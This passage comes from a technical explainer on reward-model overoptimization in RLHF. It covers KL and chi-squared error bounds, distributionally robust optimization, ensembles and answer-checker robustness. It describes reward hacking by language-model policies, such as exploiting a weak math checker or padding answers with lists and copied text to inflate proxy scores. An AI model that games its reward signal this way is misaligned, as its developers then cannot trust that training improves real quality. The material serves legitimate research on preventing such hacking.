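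A sample of this size would probably miss much rarer answers. A kind of answer that the policy gives once in a million times has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16,000. The researchers therefore also ran an adversarial search, which repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24. Llama 2's log-probability for that sequence was about −1,340, so a policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference and gain only about 0.03 in average reward. Best-of-n reaches the same KL divergence at an n of about 1.7 million, and Kwa and colleagues note that selecting high-scoring answers would raise the reward far more at that divergence.

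An adversarial search gives a lower bound on the worst-case error if the text it finds really is bad. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger search might find a higher score. But their calculation also accounts for how much optimization it takes to reach the error, which the 2ε bound does not.

### When an unlikely answer matters

The exponential tilt makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose an answer has reference probability p, and the reward model scores it Δ above the typical answer. The tilt multiplies its odds by about exp(Δ/β), so it becomes common when

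Δ/β > log(1/p).

This happens for the exploit in the earlier three-answer example once β is below about 0.43. For the best exploit found against Starling, β would have to be below about 0.002.

This calculation can make a reward model look safer than it is, because any single long text is improbable. Even if a policy gives each token of a 133-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a log-probability of −92. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all answers that share a flaw, which can be large even when each answer is rare. A search that returns one strange string provides little information about this total.

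Training can also reach an exploit in small steps. A policy learns only from answers it samples, and it will never sample a particular text with a log-probability of −1,340. But if slightly flawed answers score slightly higher, each update makes the next step toward the exploit more likely. Kwa and colleagues produced this progression by adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's scores. During PPO, a 1-billion-parameter policy first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of the word, then text made up largely of it, and proxy reward passed a billion. Throughout training, the KL penalty adjusted automatically to steer KL divergence toward a low target.

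### Why light tails did not prevent overoptimization

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the reassuring theorem seems to contradict the decline in gold reward that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent. The features that earn an answer a large undeserved score may also make the answer worse.

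Weakening the independence assumption even slightly breaks the theorem. In their counterexample, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then correct on average at every level of true reward, and its errors are light-tailed. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with lucky errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward approaches 1 and stays there. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better answers within the noisy range need less luck to pass.)

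Stronger dependence between error and true reward makes true reward fall. In the three-answer example, the errors are bounded, which is the lightest tail possible, but true reward still collapses because the one large error falls on the worst answer. The weight of the tail determines whether a KL limit can bound the proxy reward, but whether true reward falls depends on which answers have the large errors.

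### Bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards span a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy within K nats of the reference can change the average reward by at most B√(K/2). This bound is useful only for a policy that stays very close to the reference, because at 2 nats it already equals the whole range.

Bounding the reward can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the reward, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

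How developers impose the bound also matters. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with several transformations of the same reward model's scores. A judge model compared the results with the starting model, and a length-adjusted win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
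|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference answer's score | 70.8% |

Clipping failed as badly as using no bound, possibly because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the score reduced the damage. Fu and colleagues attribute part of the sigmoid's benefit to PPO's estimate of expected reward, which is easier to learn when rewards are bounded. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which doesn't use such an estimate.

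### Answer checkers in mathematical training

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems often uses the simplest bounded reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A program called a verifier, or checker, compares the policy's answer with the known solution. Every checker that accepts even one wrong answer has a worst-case error of 1, so worst-case error doesn't distinguish good checkers from bad ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two other measures, accuracy on a fixed set of answers and resistance to answers designed to fool the checker.

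Checkers based on handwritten rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones that are in an unexpected format. On average, they accepted only 86% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers. A language model can catch these wrongly rejected answers, and Huang and colleagues used one to recheck what the rules had rejected. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker becomes highly important when answers are harder to verify.

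They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with different checkers and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the true reward. The table shows three of the language-model checkers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Both are measured on answers that the rules did not accept. The fourth column averages the published success rates for six types of adversarial answer.

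| Language model in the checker | Precision | Recall | Adversarial answers accepted | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 18% | Stable |
| The same model, fine-tuned for checking | 0.73 | 0.62 | 22% | Collapsed |
| xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without written reasoning | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | Stable |

Fine-tuning made the first model more accurate, but training with it became less safe. After about 450 updates, the reward from the fine-tuned checker jumped while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell sharply. Even the best policy from that run averaged 55.6 on six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 with the general model and 55.0 with rules alone. When xVerify-3B was the checker, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

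Accuracy did not predict which run would fail, since the least and most accurate of the three checkers both gave stable training. Resistance to adversarial answers ranked them correctly, but this is weak evidence, because there were only three checkers and the first two were only four percentage points apart. The test also had an advantage because Huang and colleagues designed it after the collapse and based it partly on what the policy had done to the fine-tuned checker.

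The two measures can disagree widely. Another fine-tuned checker, general-verifier, matched xVerify-3B's precision and had higher recall (0.86), but it accepted 14% of the adversarial answers. Using a larger model helped but did not guarantee safety. Across all 13 types, a general 72-billion-parameter model accepted 1.2%, while a mathematics-specialized model of the same size accepted 12%.

The general 1.5-billion-parameter checker is the most informative case, because it was easy to fool but the policy trained against it never exploited its flaws. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find them. If so, a high rate of accepted adversarial answers indicates what some policy could exploit, and the same checker could fail when developers use it to train a stronger policy.

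## Distributionally robust error and the choice of uncertainty set

A flaw in a reward model does harm only if training can make the flawed answers common. Worst-case error does not account for whether training can do this, and average error weights flawed answers as if they stayed as rare as they are under the reference policy. Distributionally robust error weights a rare mistake by how common it can become under the distributions in the uncertainty set.

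Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which comes from operations research, looks for the decision with the lowest expected loss under the least favorable distribution in a chosen uncertainty set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how many papers to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early uncertainty sets contained the distributions that matched a few known averages, such as the mean and variance. Because very different distributions can share those averages, later researchers used all distributions within some radius of a reference distribution, so that a radius of zero leaves only the reference distribution.

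### What can be uncertain

In work on reward models, the uncertainty set can cover training data, outputs or reward functions. A set over training data contains other mixtures of prompts and comparisons, and developers use it while fitting the reward model. A set over outputs contains other distributions of answers. It is the most directly relevant to harm, because the trained policy is itself a distribution of answers and may belong to the set. A set over reward functions contains candidates for the true reward, and the policy stays fixed.

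For the first two, someone must also decide how to measure distance between distributions.

| Set around a reference distribution | Distributions it includes | Distributions it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Those that make rare answers common, at a cost that grows with the logarithm of the increase | Any that give probability to answers the reference never gives |
| Chi-squared | The same kind, at a cost that grows in proportion to the increase | The same |
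| Total variation | Those that move a fixed share of the probability to any answers at all | Any that move a larger share |
| Wasserstein | Those that move probability to new answers close to the old ones | Any that move much probability far away |
| Group-based | Every mixture of some fixed groups | Any that change the mix of answers within a group |

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review, contrasts the restriction on KL sets with total variation. The restriction matters when developers know the reference policy only through a sample, because a KL set around the sample contains only reweightings of the sampled answers. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that such sets typically have no chance of containing the true distribution. The restriction seems harmless when the policy itself is known and is a language model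 that gives every text some probability.

Wasserstein sets avoid this problem because they account for how far probability moves. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) also found, in a numerical test, that they gave more realistic worst cases than sets based on a divergence related to KL. But they require a distance between texts, and a distance based on wording would place a correct proof very close to one with a wrong sign.

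Robust error is easiest to compute for group-based sets. Mean error is linear in the mixture, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, and the robust error is the highest group average. The result therefore depends on how the groups are chosen. In the earlier example with good, neutral and exploit answers, grouping prompts by topic would give a robust error of 0.004 if the exploit were equally common in every topic, while a group made up only of exploits would give 4.

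### A bound for every policy within a KL radius

Let e = r − t be the reward model's error, and consider every distribution Q of answers with KL(Q ‖ π₀) ≤ ρ. Finding the worst Q directly would mean searching over an enormous number of distributions. A standard result, the KL dual, reduces this to a search over one positive number λ:

max E_Q[e] = inf over λ > 0 of { λ log E_π₀[exp(e/λ)] + λρ }.

The proof reuses the argument for the exponential tilt. For any reward r, no policy's value of E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) exceeds β log E_π₀[exp(r/β)]. Putting e in place of r and λ in place of β gives

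E_Q[e] ≤ λ log E_π₀[exp(e/λ)] + λ KL(Q ‖ π₀).

Replacing the KL divergence with its limit ρ gives the expression in braces. This expression is a valid bound for every λ, so its smallest value over λ is also a valid bound. That smallest bound is exact because the worst distribution is an exponential tilt by the error instead of the reward, with λ chosen so that the KL divergence equals ρ. If ρ is too large for any such λ to exist, the bound is the worst-case error.

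The trained policy is one of the distributions Q whenever its KL divergence is at most ρ. The robust error therefore bounds its on-policy error, whether the policy came from PPO, best-of-n or any other method. It also bounds regret, which, as shown earlier, is at most E_π[e] − E_π\*[e], where π\* is the best policy within the same budget. If the reward model never underrates an answer, subtracting the second term can only lower this limit, so regret is at most the robust error. Otherwise, regret is at most twice the robust error computed from |e|.

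### The bound in the three-answer example

The exploit makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's answers and has an error of 4, while all other errors are zero. The average in the formula is therefore 0.999 + 0.001 exp(4/λ). For the policy trained with β = 1, the KL divergence is about 0.104 nats and the best λ is about 1.08. The two terms are 0.042 and 0.112, which add up to 0.15. The table gives the result of the same calculation for each policy, with that policy's KL divergence as the radius.

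| Policy | KL radius (nats) | Largest exploit share within the radius | Bound on error | Actual on-policy error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.10 | 3.9% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| β = 2/3 | 0.39 | 10.4% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.20 | 25.5% | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| β = 0.25 | 6.55 | 96.8% | 3.87 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

The bound rises with the harm from row to row, unlike average and worst-case error. It is loose at small radii because part of the policy's KL divergence comes from making good answers more common, whereas all of the worst distribution's comes from making the exploit more common.

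The method of optimization matters too. At about 2.2 nats, as shown earlier, best-of-n brings true reward to its peak, while an exponential tilt lowers it to about zero. The bound at that radius is 1.66, although the on-policy error for best-of-n is only 0.15. Because the bound has to cover both policies, it can't be used to distinguish them.

The robust error depends on the radius. For this reward model, the bound ranges from 0.004 at radius zero to 4 at a radius of log 1,000, or 6.91 nats. A set of radius ρ includes policies that always give one kind of answer, provided its reference probability is at least e^(−ρ). In the PPO experiments by Coste and colleagues, most runs stayed below 150 nats by their measure. A set with that radius includes policies that always give an answer whose reference probability was 10⁻⁶⁵, so the robust error is practically the worst-case error. Robust error is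 informative only when developers know in advance that the policy will stop at a much smaller divergence.

### Normal, heavy-tailed and unsampled errors

If errors are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the first term in the dual is m + s²/(2λ). The best λ is s/√(2ρ), which gives a bound of m + s√(2ρ). At ρ = 2 nats, optimization can add at most two standard deviations to the mean error.

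Applying this formula to errors that are not normally distributed is risky. The three-answer errors have a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.126, so the formula would give 0.46 at a radius of 6.55 nats, about an eighth of the correct bound. Even at 0.104 nats it gives 0.062, less than the actual on-policy error of 0.067.

For heavy-tailed errors, the average of exp(e/λ) is infinite for every λ, so the bound is infinite at any radius above zero. This agrees with a theorem by Kwa and colleagues, which shows that under such errors proxy reward can grow without limit while KL divergence stays close to zero.

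An estimate from a sample would not reveal this, because the estimate can never exceed the largest error in the sample. Ordinary rare errors cause the same problem. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the estimated robust error is zero at every radius. The calculation also requires a true reward for every sampled answer, so someone has to judge them all.

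### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared bound

The chi-squared divergence is χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²], which is one less than the coverage coefficient C. The argument behind the earlier bound with C also gives a slightly tighter one:

E_π[e] ≤ E_π₀[e] + s √χ²(π ‖ π₀),

where s is again the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. This bound stays finite for heavy-tailed errors as long as their variance is finite.

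*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy using the same idea. A proxy is correlated if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, which here means the reference policy. A traffic simulation in the paper shows how optimizing such a proxy can still go wrong. Some of the cars are autonomous, and the designers want short commutes but reward average speed. Under normal human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained on average speed makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them never arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when training on a correlated proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's.

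Their main theorem limits how bad this can get. Rescale the proxy and true rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them R and T, with correlation c. The proxy can then be split into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder U that is uncorrelated with it:

R = cT + √(1 − c²) U.

U also has mean 0 and variance 1, so its average under the trained policy is at most √χ². Taking averages and solving for the true reward gives

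E_π[T] ≥ (E_π[R] − √(1 − c²) √χ²) / c.

If the right-hand side is above zero, true reward has improved. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.92, and both chi-squared bounds are very close to the actual values.

| Policy | Chi-squared divergence | Bound on error | Actual on-policy error | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.088 | 0.067 | +0.097 | +0.112 |
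| β = 2/3 | 4.33 | 0.267 | 0.251 | +0.142 | +0.150 |
| β = 0.5 | 39.6 | 0.799 | 0.791 | +0.065 | +0.065 |
| β = 0.25 | 925 | 3.850 | 3.850 | −1.054 | −1.029 |

The chi-squared divergence does better than KL here because it is most sensitive to answers whose probability has grown many times over, which in this example are the exploits. But the calculation uses the exact correlation, which a developer would have to estimate from a sample. If the sample contains no exploits, the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula counts every gain in proxy reward as real.

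Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, approach the problem from the other side. They fix the policy and consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. Splitting the true reward instead of the proxy gives T = cR + √(1 − c²) V, where V is uncorrelated with R. The squared averages of R and V under the trained policy add up to at most χ², so

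E_π[T] ≥ c E_π[R] − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − E_π[R]²).

Some reward function in the set attains this value, so no better guarantee is possible from the correlation alone. With only three possible answers, the bound equals the actual change in true reward in every row of the table. If the policy does something that the reference policy never does, there is no guarantee, because the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there, which can be arbitrarily low.

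Laidlaw and colleagues used their theorem to design a penalty and tested it in five environments, with five runs per setting. One environment was a language-model task that used a larger reward model as the true reward. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered the median true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The median was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27).

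In a simulation of insulin dosing, what the penalty compared mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. A KL penalty on the policy's individual actions left true reward at −73.4 (in thousands), slightly below the base policy's −72.6. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action raised it to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. The action penalty had allowed small changes in dosing that added up to very different glucose levels. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of comparison are the same. The figures are for the penalty strength that performed best for each type, and a developer without access to the true reward couldn't have selected it by comparing results.

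Liu and colleagues trained policies directly on the worst reward function in their set. These policies had a higher worst-case reward than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. This is unsurprising, since only Liu and colleagues' method optimizes worst-case reward. Their policies also had higher and less variable average rewards over a wide range of possible correlations between proxy and true reward.

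### Fitting the reward model to its hardest comparisons

Developers can apply DRO while fitting the reward model, instead of using it to protect the policy from a finished one. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, minimize the usual preference loss under the worst distribution within a total variation distance ρ of the training data. In practice, they do this separately for each small batch of comparisons. The worst-case weighting moves a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, and the reward model trains on the reweighted batch.

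They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, whose prompts come from other sources. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors from five runs.

| Radius ρ | All categories | Reasoning | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 44.3 ± 0.4 |
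| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 42.5 ± 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 33.5 ± 3.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 32.3 ± 7.5 |

The best overall gain, 0.6 points, is within the margin of error. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, but accuracy on hard chat questions fell by 2.5. Mandal and colleagues attribute the collapse at larger radii to the large class of shifts that the reward model must withstand. Mislabeled data may also contribute. At ρ = 1, the reward model learns only from the comparison it gets most wrong in each batch, and with noisy labels that comparison is often mislabeled.

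The researchers also trained policies with a similarly reweighted version of PPO and tested whether each policy gave the better of two existing answers a higher probability. In single runs on RewardBench, this accuracy was 48.7% with standard training and 52.3% at ρ = 0.1. The test doesn't use answers written by the policies themselves, so it can't detect overoptimization.

As with Ackermann and colleagues' weights, this reweighting can't correct the score of an exploit that is missing from the data.

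### Ensemble rules as versions of one formula

An ensemble of reward models gives each answer several scores, and their spread is a rough guide to how uncertain the score is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives Coste and colleagues' three rules for combining the scores (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) from KL-based distributionally robust optimization.

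Let p be the distribution of plausible scores for one answer, such as an equal chance of each ensemble member's score. Imagine an opponent who can replace p with any distribution Q in order to lower the expected score but must pay β times the KL divergence from p to do so. The effective reward is the lowest value the opponent can reach:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

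This is the identity from the KL dual, applied to −r. The opponent's best choice multiplies each score's probability by exp(−r/β), which shifts weight toward the lowest scores.

When β is very large, changing p costs too much, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. Between these limits, expanding the logarithm gives

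mean − variance/(2β) + smaller terms,

and the smaller terms vanish if the scores are normally distributed. So the variance-penalized rule is an approximation with a penalty weight of 1/(2β).

If four members of an ensemble score an answer at 3 and the fifth scores it at −1, the mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.20 | 2.20 |
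| 5 | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |
| Approaching 0 | −1.00 | No lower limit |

At β = 0.25, the approximation falls far below the lowest score any ensemble member gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer details of a distribution. Even a variance estimated from five scores has a typical error of about 71%.

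Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the opponent as for the policy's KL penalty, although they acknowledge that the two need not be equal. In the exponential tilt, each ensemble member would give the same answer a different factor exp(r/β). When the two β values are equal, the mean score uses the geometric mean of these factors, while the effective reward uses their harmonic mean, which a single small factor can lower sharply. The formula comes from theory, and they trained no policies to test it.

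The opponent in this derivation can discount a different ensemble member for each answer. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) instead used the single reward function that gives the policy the lowest average score, which is less pessimistic. They still considered optimizing that worst case alone too conservative, so they combined it with the score from the reward model's most confident output. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, training on the combined score found the best policy, while training on one reward model didn't.

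### Errors that all members share

The first results for ensembles were encouraging. Under best-of-n, Coste and colleagues' minimum and variance-penalized rules prevented overoptimization and raised the final gold reward above that of the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The advantage remained with larger reward models or more data.

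The five reward models differed only in the random initialization of the final layer and the order of the training data. The synthetic labels also favored ensembles, because randomly flipped labels affect each reward model somewhat differently. When noise leads one model to overrate an answer, the models therefore tend to disagree about it.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points on the two tasks with human preference labels. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same 16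 candidates more than half the time.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n summarization with 3-billion-parameter reward models, summaries selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average, as scored by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for those whose members didn't. Taking the minimum of the members' scores was generally worse than taking the mean.

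Under reinforcement learning, even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate overoptimization. The judge's scores fell least often with these ensembles, but a separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more declines than the judge did.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that training had exaggerated. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was instead factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them harder to contradict. All the ensemble members rewarded these patterns, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

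If the fifth member in the numerical example above also scored the answer 3, the mean, the minimum, the variance-penalized score and the effective reward would all be 3. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensemble members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where optimization can take the policy.

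A larger ensemble doesn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as reward models from the same training process are added, the policy trained on their mean approaches the one trained on the process's average reward function. If that average is biased, the bias remains. The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, but the constant in the bound can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With M = 3 and β = 0.25, that is about 10¹¹, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many reward models would be enough.

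### Better training and better prediction

Most of these experiments compare ways of training a policy. To test robust error as a predictor, researchers would have to calculate it for many reward models, then train a policy against each in the same way and check whether higher robust error meant greater regret. Wen and colleagues did this for accuracy, but none of the experiments with penalties, reweighting or ensembles did it for robust error. A robust method can also help for reasons other than its choice of uncertainty set. A strong penalty, for example, limits harm by keeping the policy close to the reference, even if the uncertainty set behind it is badly wrong.

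Robust error can also be the same whether optimization causes harm or improves true reward, whatever the radius. Suppose the rare answer in the three-answer example were excellent instead of an exploit, with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 5. The error would still be 4 on 0.1% of answers, so average error, worst-case error and robust error at every radius would be unchanged. But stronger optimization would steadily raise true reward toward its maximum.

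A formula by Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains the difference. The proxy's error e multiplies each answer's weight in the exponential tilt by exp(e/β). Compared with training on the true reward at the same β, training on the proxy gives lower true reward if this factor tends to be larger for worse answers, and higher true reward if it tends to be larger for better ones. At β = 0.5, the exploit makes true reward 0.29 lower than training on the true reward would. The overrated excellent answer makes it 0.51 higher, because the inflated score moves the policy further from the reference and toward that answer.

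## Worst-case value against worst-case regret in training

Maximizing worst-case reward can make a decision too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) illustrates this with a newsvendor who buys newspapers at 0.1 each, sells them at 2 and faces a demand of about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Unsold newspapers cost little, so the best order is about 117. The order that maximizes worst-case profit over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance of 10 is about 112. Under most of the normal distributions in that set, the cautious order earns less, and where it earns more, the difference is smaller.

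Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies on worst-case value and on worst-case regret, using the same uncertainty about rewards for both. The regret method, distributionally robust regret optimization, minimizes the largest shortfall, over all the distributions that might be true, from the best decision for each.

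### From a Wasserstein set to a distance δ

Users disagree about answers, so Wang and colleagues represent the true reward as a probability distribution over reward functions. Their uncertainty set contains every such distribution within Wasserstein distance δ of the proxy.

For each prompt, this set reduces to something simpler. A policy's expected reward depends only on each answer's average reward across users. If a distribution is within δ of the proxy, so is its average, because the distance to an average is never more than the average distance. Conversely, any list of rewards within δ of the proxy's belongs to the set, as the case in which all users share that list. With proxy rewards r₁, …, r_n for the n possible answers, the set therefore amounts to all reward lists s with

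|s₁ − r₁| + … + |s_n − r_n| ≤ δ.

So δ is the total error allowed across all answers to one prompt. Wang and colleagues also analyze other distances, but this one gives the simplest training rule.

### The two objectives

An opponent who wants to lower a policy's expected reward should spend the whole budget δ on the policy's most probable answer. The worst-case value of a policy π is therefore

E_π[r] − δ max π_i.

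Worst-case regret compares π with the best policy for the same reward list, which always gives the answer with the highest reward. If that is answer i, raising its reward by δ adds δ to the best policy's reward but only δπ_i to that of π. No other use of the budget widens the gap more, so worst-case regret is

max over i of { r_i + δ(1 − π_i) } − E_π[r].

Fiechtner and Blanchet proved that computing worst-case regret is NP-hard for some simple kinds of loss, but here it takes one line.

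Suppose a prompt has three answers with proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ = 0.5. Wang and colleagues proved that an equal mix of the k highest-scoring answers maximizes worst-case value, for some k. The worst-case value of such a mix is its average proxy reward minus δ/k, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for one answer, 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 for two, and about 0.6 − 0.17 = 0.43 for three. The best choice is therefore a 50/50 mix of the first two. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret makes r_i − δπ_i equal for the answers it uses, where r_i is the proxy reward of answer i and π_i is its probability. Solving 1 − 0.5π₁ = 0.8 − 0.5(1 − π₁) gives π₁ = 0.7, a 70/30 mix.

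| Mix of the first two answers | Proxy reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 70/30 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 50/50 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

If the true reward for the first answer is 1.5, the 70/30 policy averages 1.29. If the true reward for the second is 1.3, the policy averages 1.09. In both cases its regret, the shortfall from always giving the best answer, is 0.21.

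Swapping the proxy rewards of the first two answers would reverse the regret policy's 70/30 mix but leave the worst-case-value policy's 50/50 mix unchanged. In the worst-case-value policy, the proxy serves to rule out the third answer, but its ranking of the other two has no effect. The mix stays at 50/50 for every δ between 0.2 and 1.8, while the regret policy moves gradually from 100/0 to 56/44.

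Using the ranking helps only if the ranking is right. If the true rewards equal the proxy rewards, the 70/30 mix earns 0.94 and the 50/50 mix earns 0.90. If the first answer's true reward is 0.5, the 70/30 mix earns 0.59 and the 50/50 mix earns 0.65. Wang and colleagues proved that the regret policy does at least as well as the worst-case-value policy whenever the proxy ranks all answers correctly. In that case, however, always giving the top-scoring answer is better than either. The theorem therefore helps explain why the regret method might beat worst-case value, but not ordinary training.

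### The training rule and the size of δ

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Wang and colleagues work with groups of 16 sampled answers. They build on GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Before this step, the "hard" regret method adds δ to the score of the answer with the highest r_i − δπ_i. The "soft" method spreads the bonus over the group, giving more to answers that score well but are still improbable. Differentiating worst-case value in the same way gives a penalty of δ on the most probable answer.

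The recommended way to choose a starting δ is to score some of the initial policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model and add up the differences. In the main experiment, the fixed δ was 40, or 2.5 for each sampled answer. The soft method instead set δ to 10 times the current KL divergence, because reward error can grow as the policy moves away from the reference. At a KL divergence of 32.5 nats, δ is about 325.

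The multiplier of 10, the largest value tried, was chosen using the gold model's scores for the trained policies. A developer wouldn't normally have those scores. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives a general decision method that doesn't require a calibrated uncertainty set. It limits the gap between a decision's worst-case loss and the lowest possible worst-case loss, for all sizes of the set at once.

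A δ of 40 is large enough to obscure the differences between proxy scores. If one of 16 answers gets a bonus of 40 and the original scores differ by only a point or so, GRPO's rescaling puts that answer near +3.9 and all the others near −0.26. A penalty of 40 on the most probable answer reverses the signs, so training mostly pushes that answer down and does little to favor the better answers among the other 15. This could make worst-case value perform badly even if its principle were sound.

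As published, the soft method has the opposite problem. When the scores in a group are similar, its formula limits each bonus to roughly 16δ times the least probable answer's share of the group's total probability. Two 128-token answers whose tokens have typical probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 differ in total probability by a factor of about 700,000. Even with δ at 325, no bonus in a group containing both could be much above 0.007. If the code follows the formula, the soft method should behave almost like plain GRPO, and the theory doesn't explain its better results.

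### Nine training methods compared

The policy was the chat model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and the prompts came from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy was a 184-million-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 20,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, a larger public reward model of the same DeBERTa family. After fine-tuning, the proxy and gold models agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Each run had 300 updates and no KL penalty.

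The comparison included PPO, GRPO, two ensemble rules and two other countermeasures. BSPO discourages answers unlike those in the preference data, and InfoRM penalizes answers that an auxiliary reward model encodes in an unusual way. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, averaged over five runs, with the proxy reward and KL divergence at the same point. Both rewards are reported as gains over the initial policy.

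| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, soft, δ growing with KL | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
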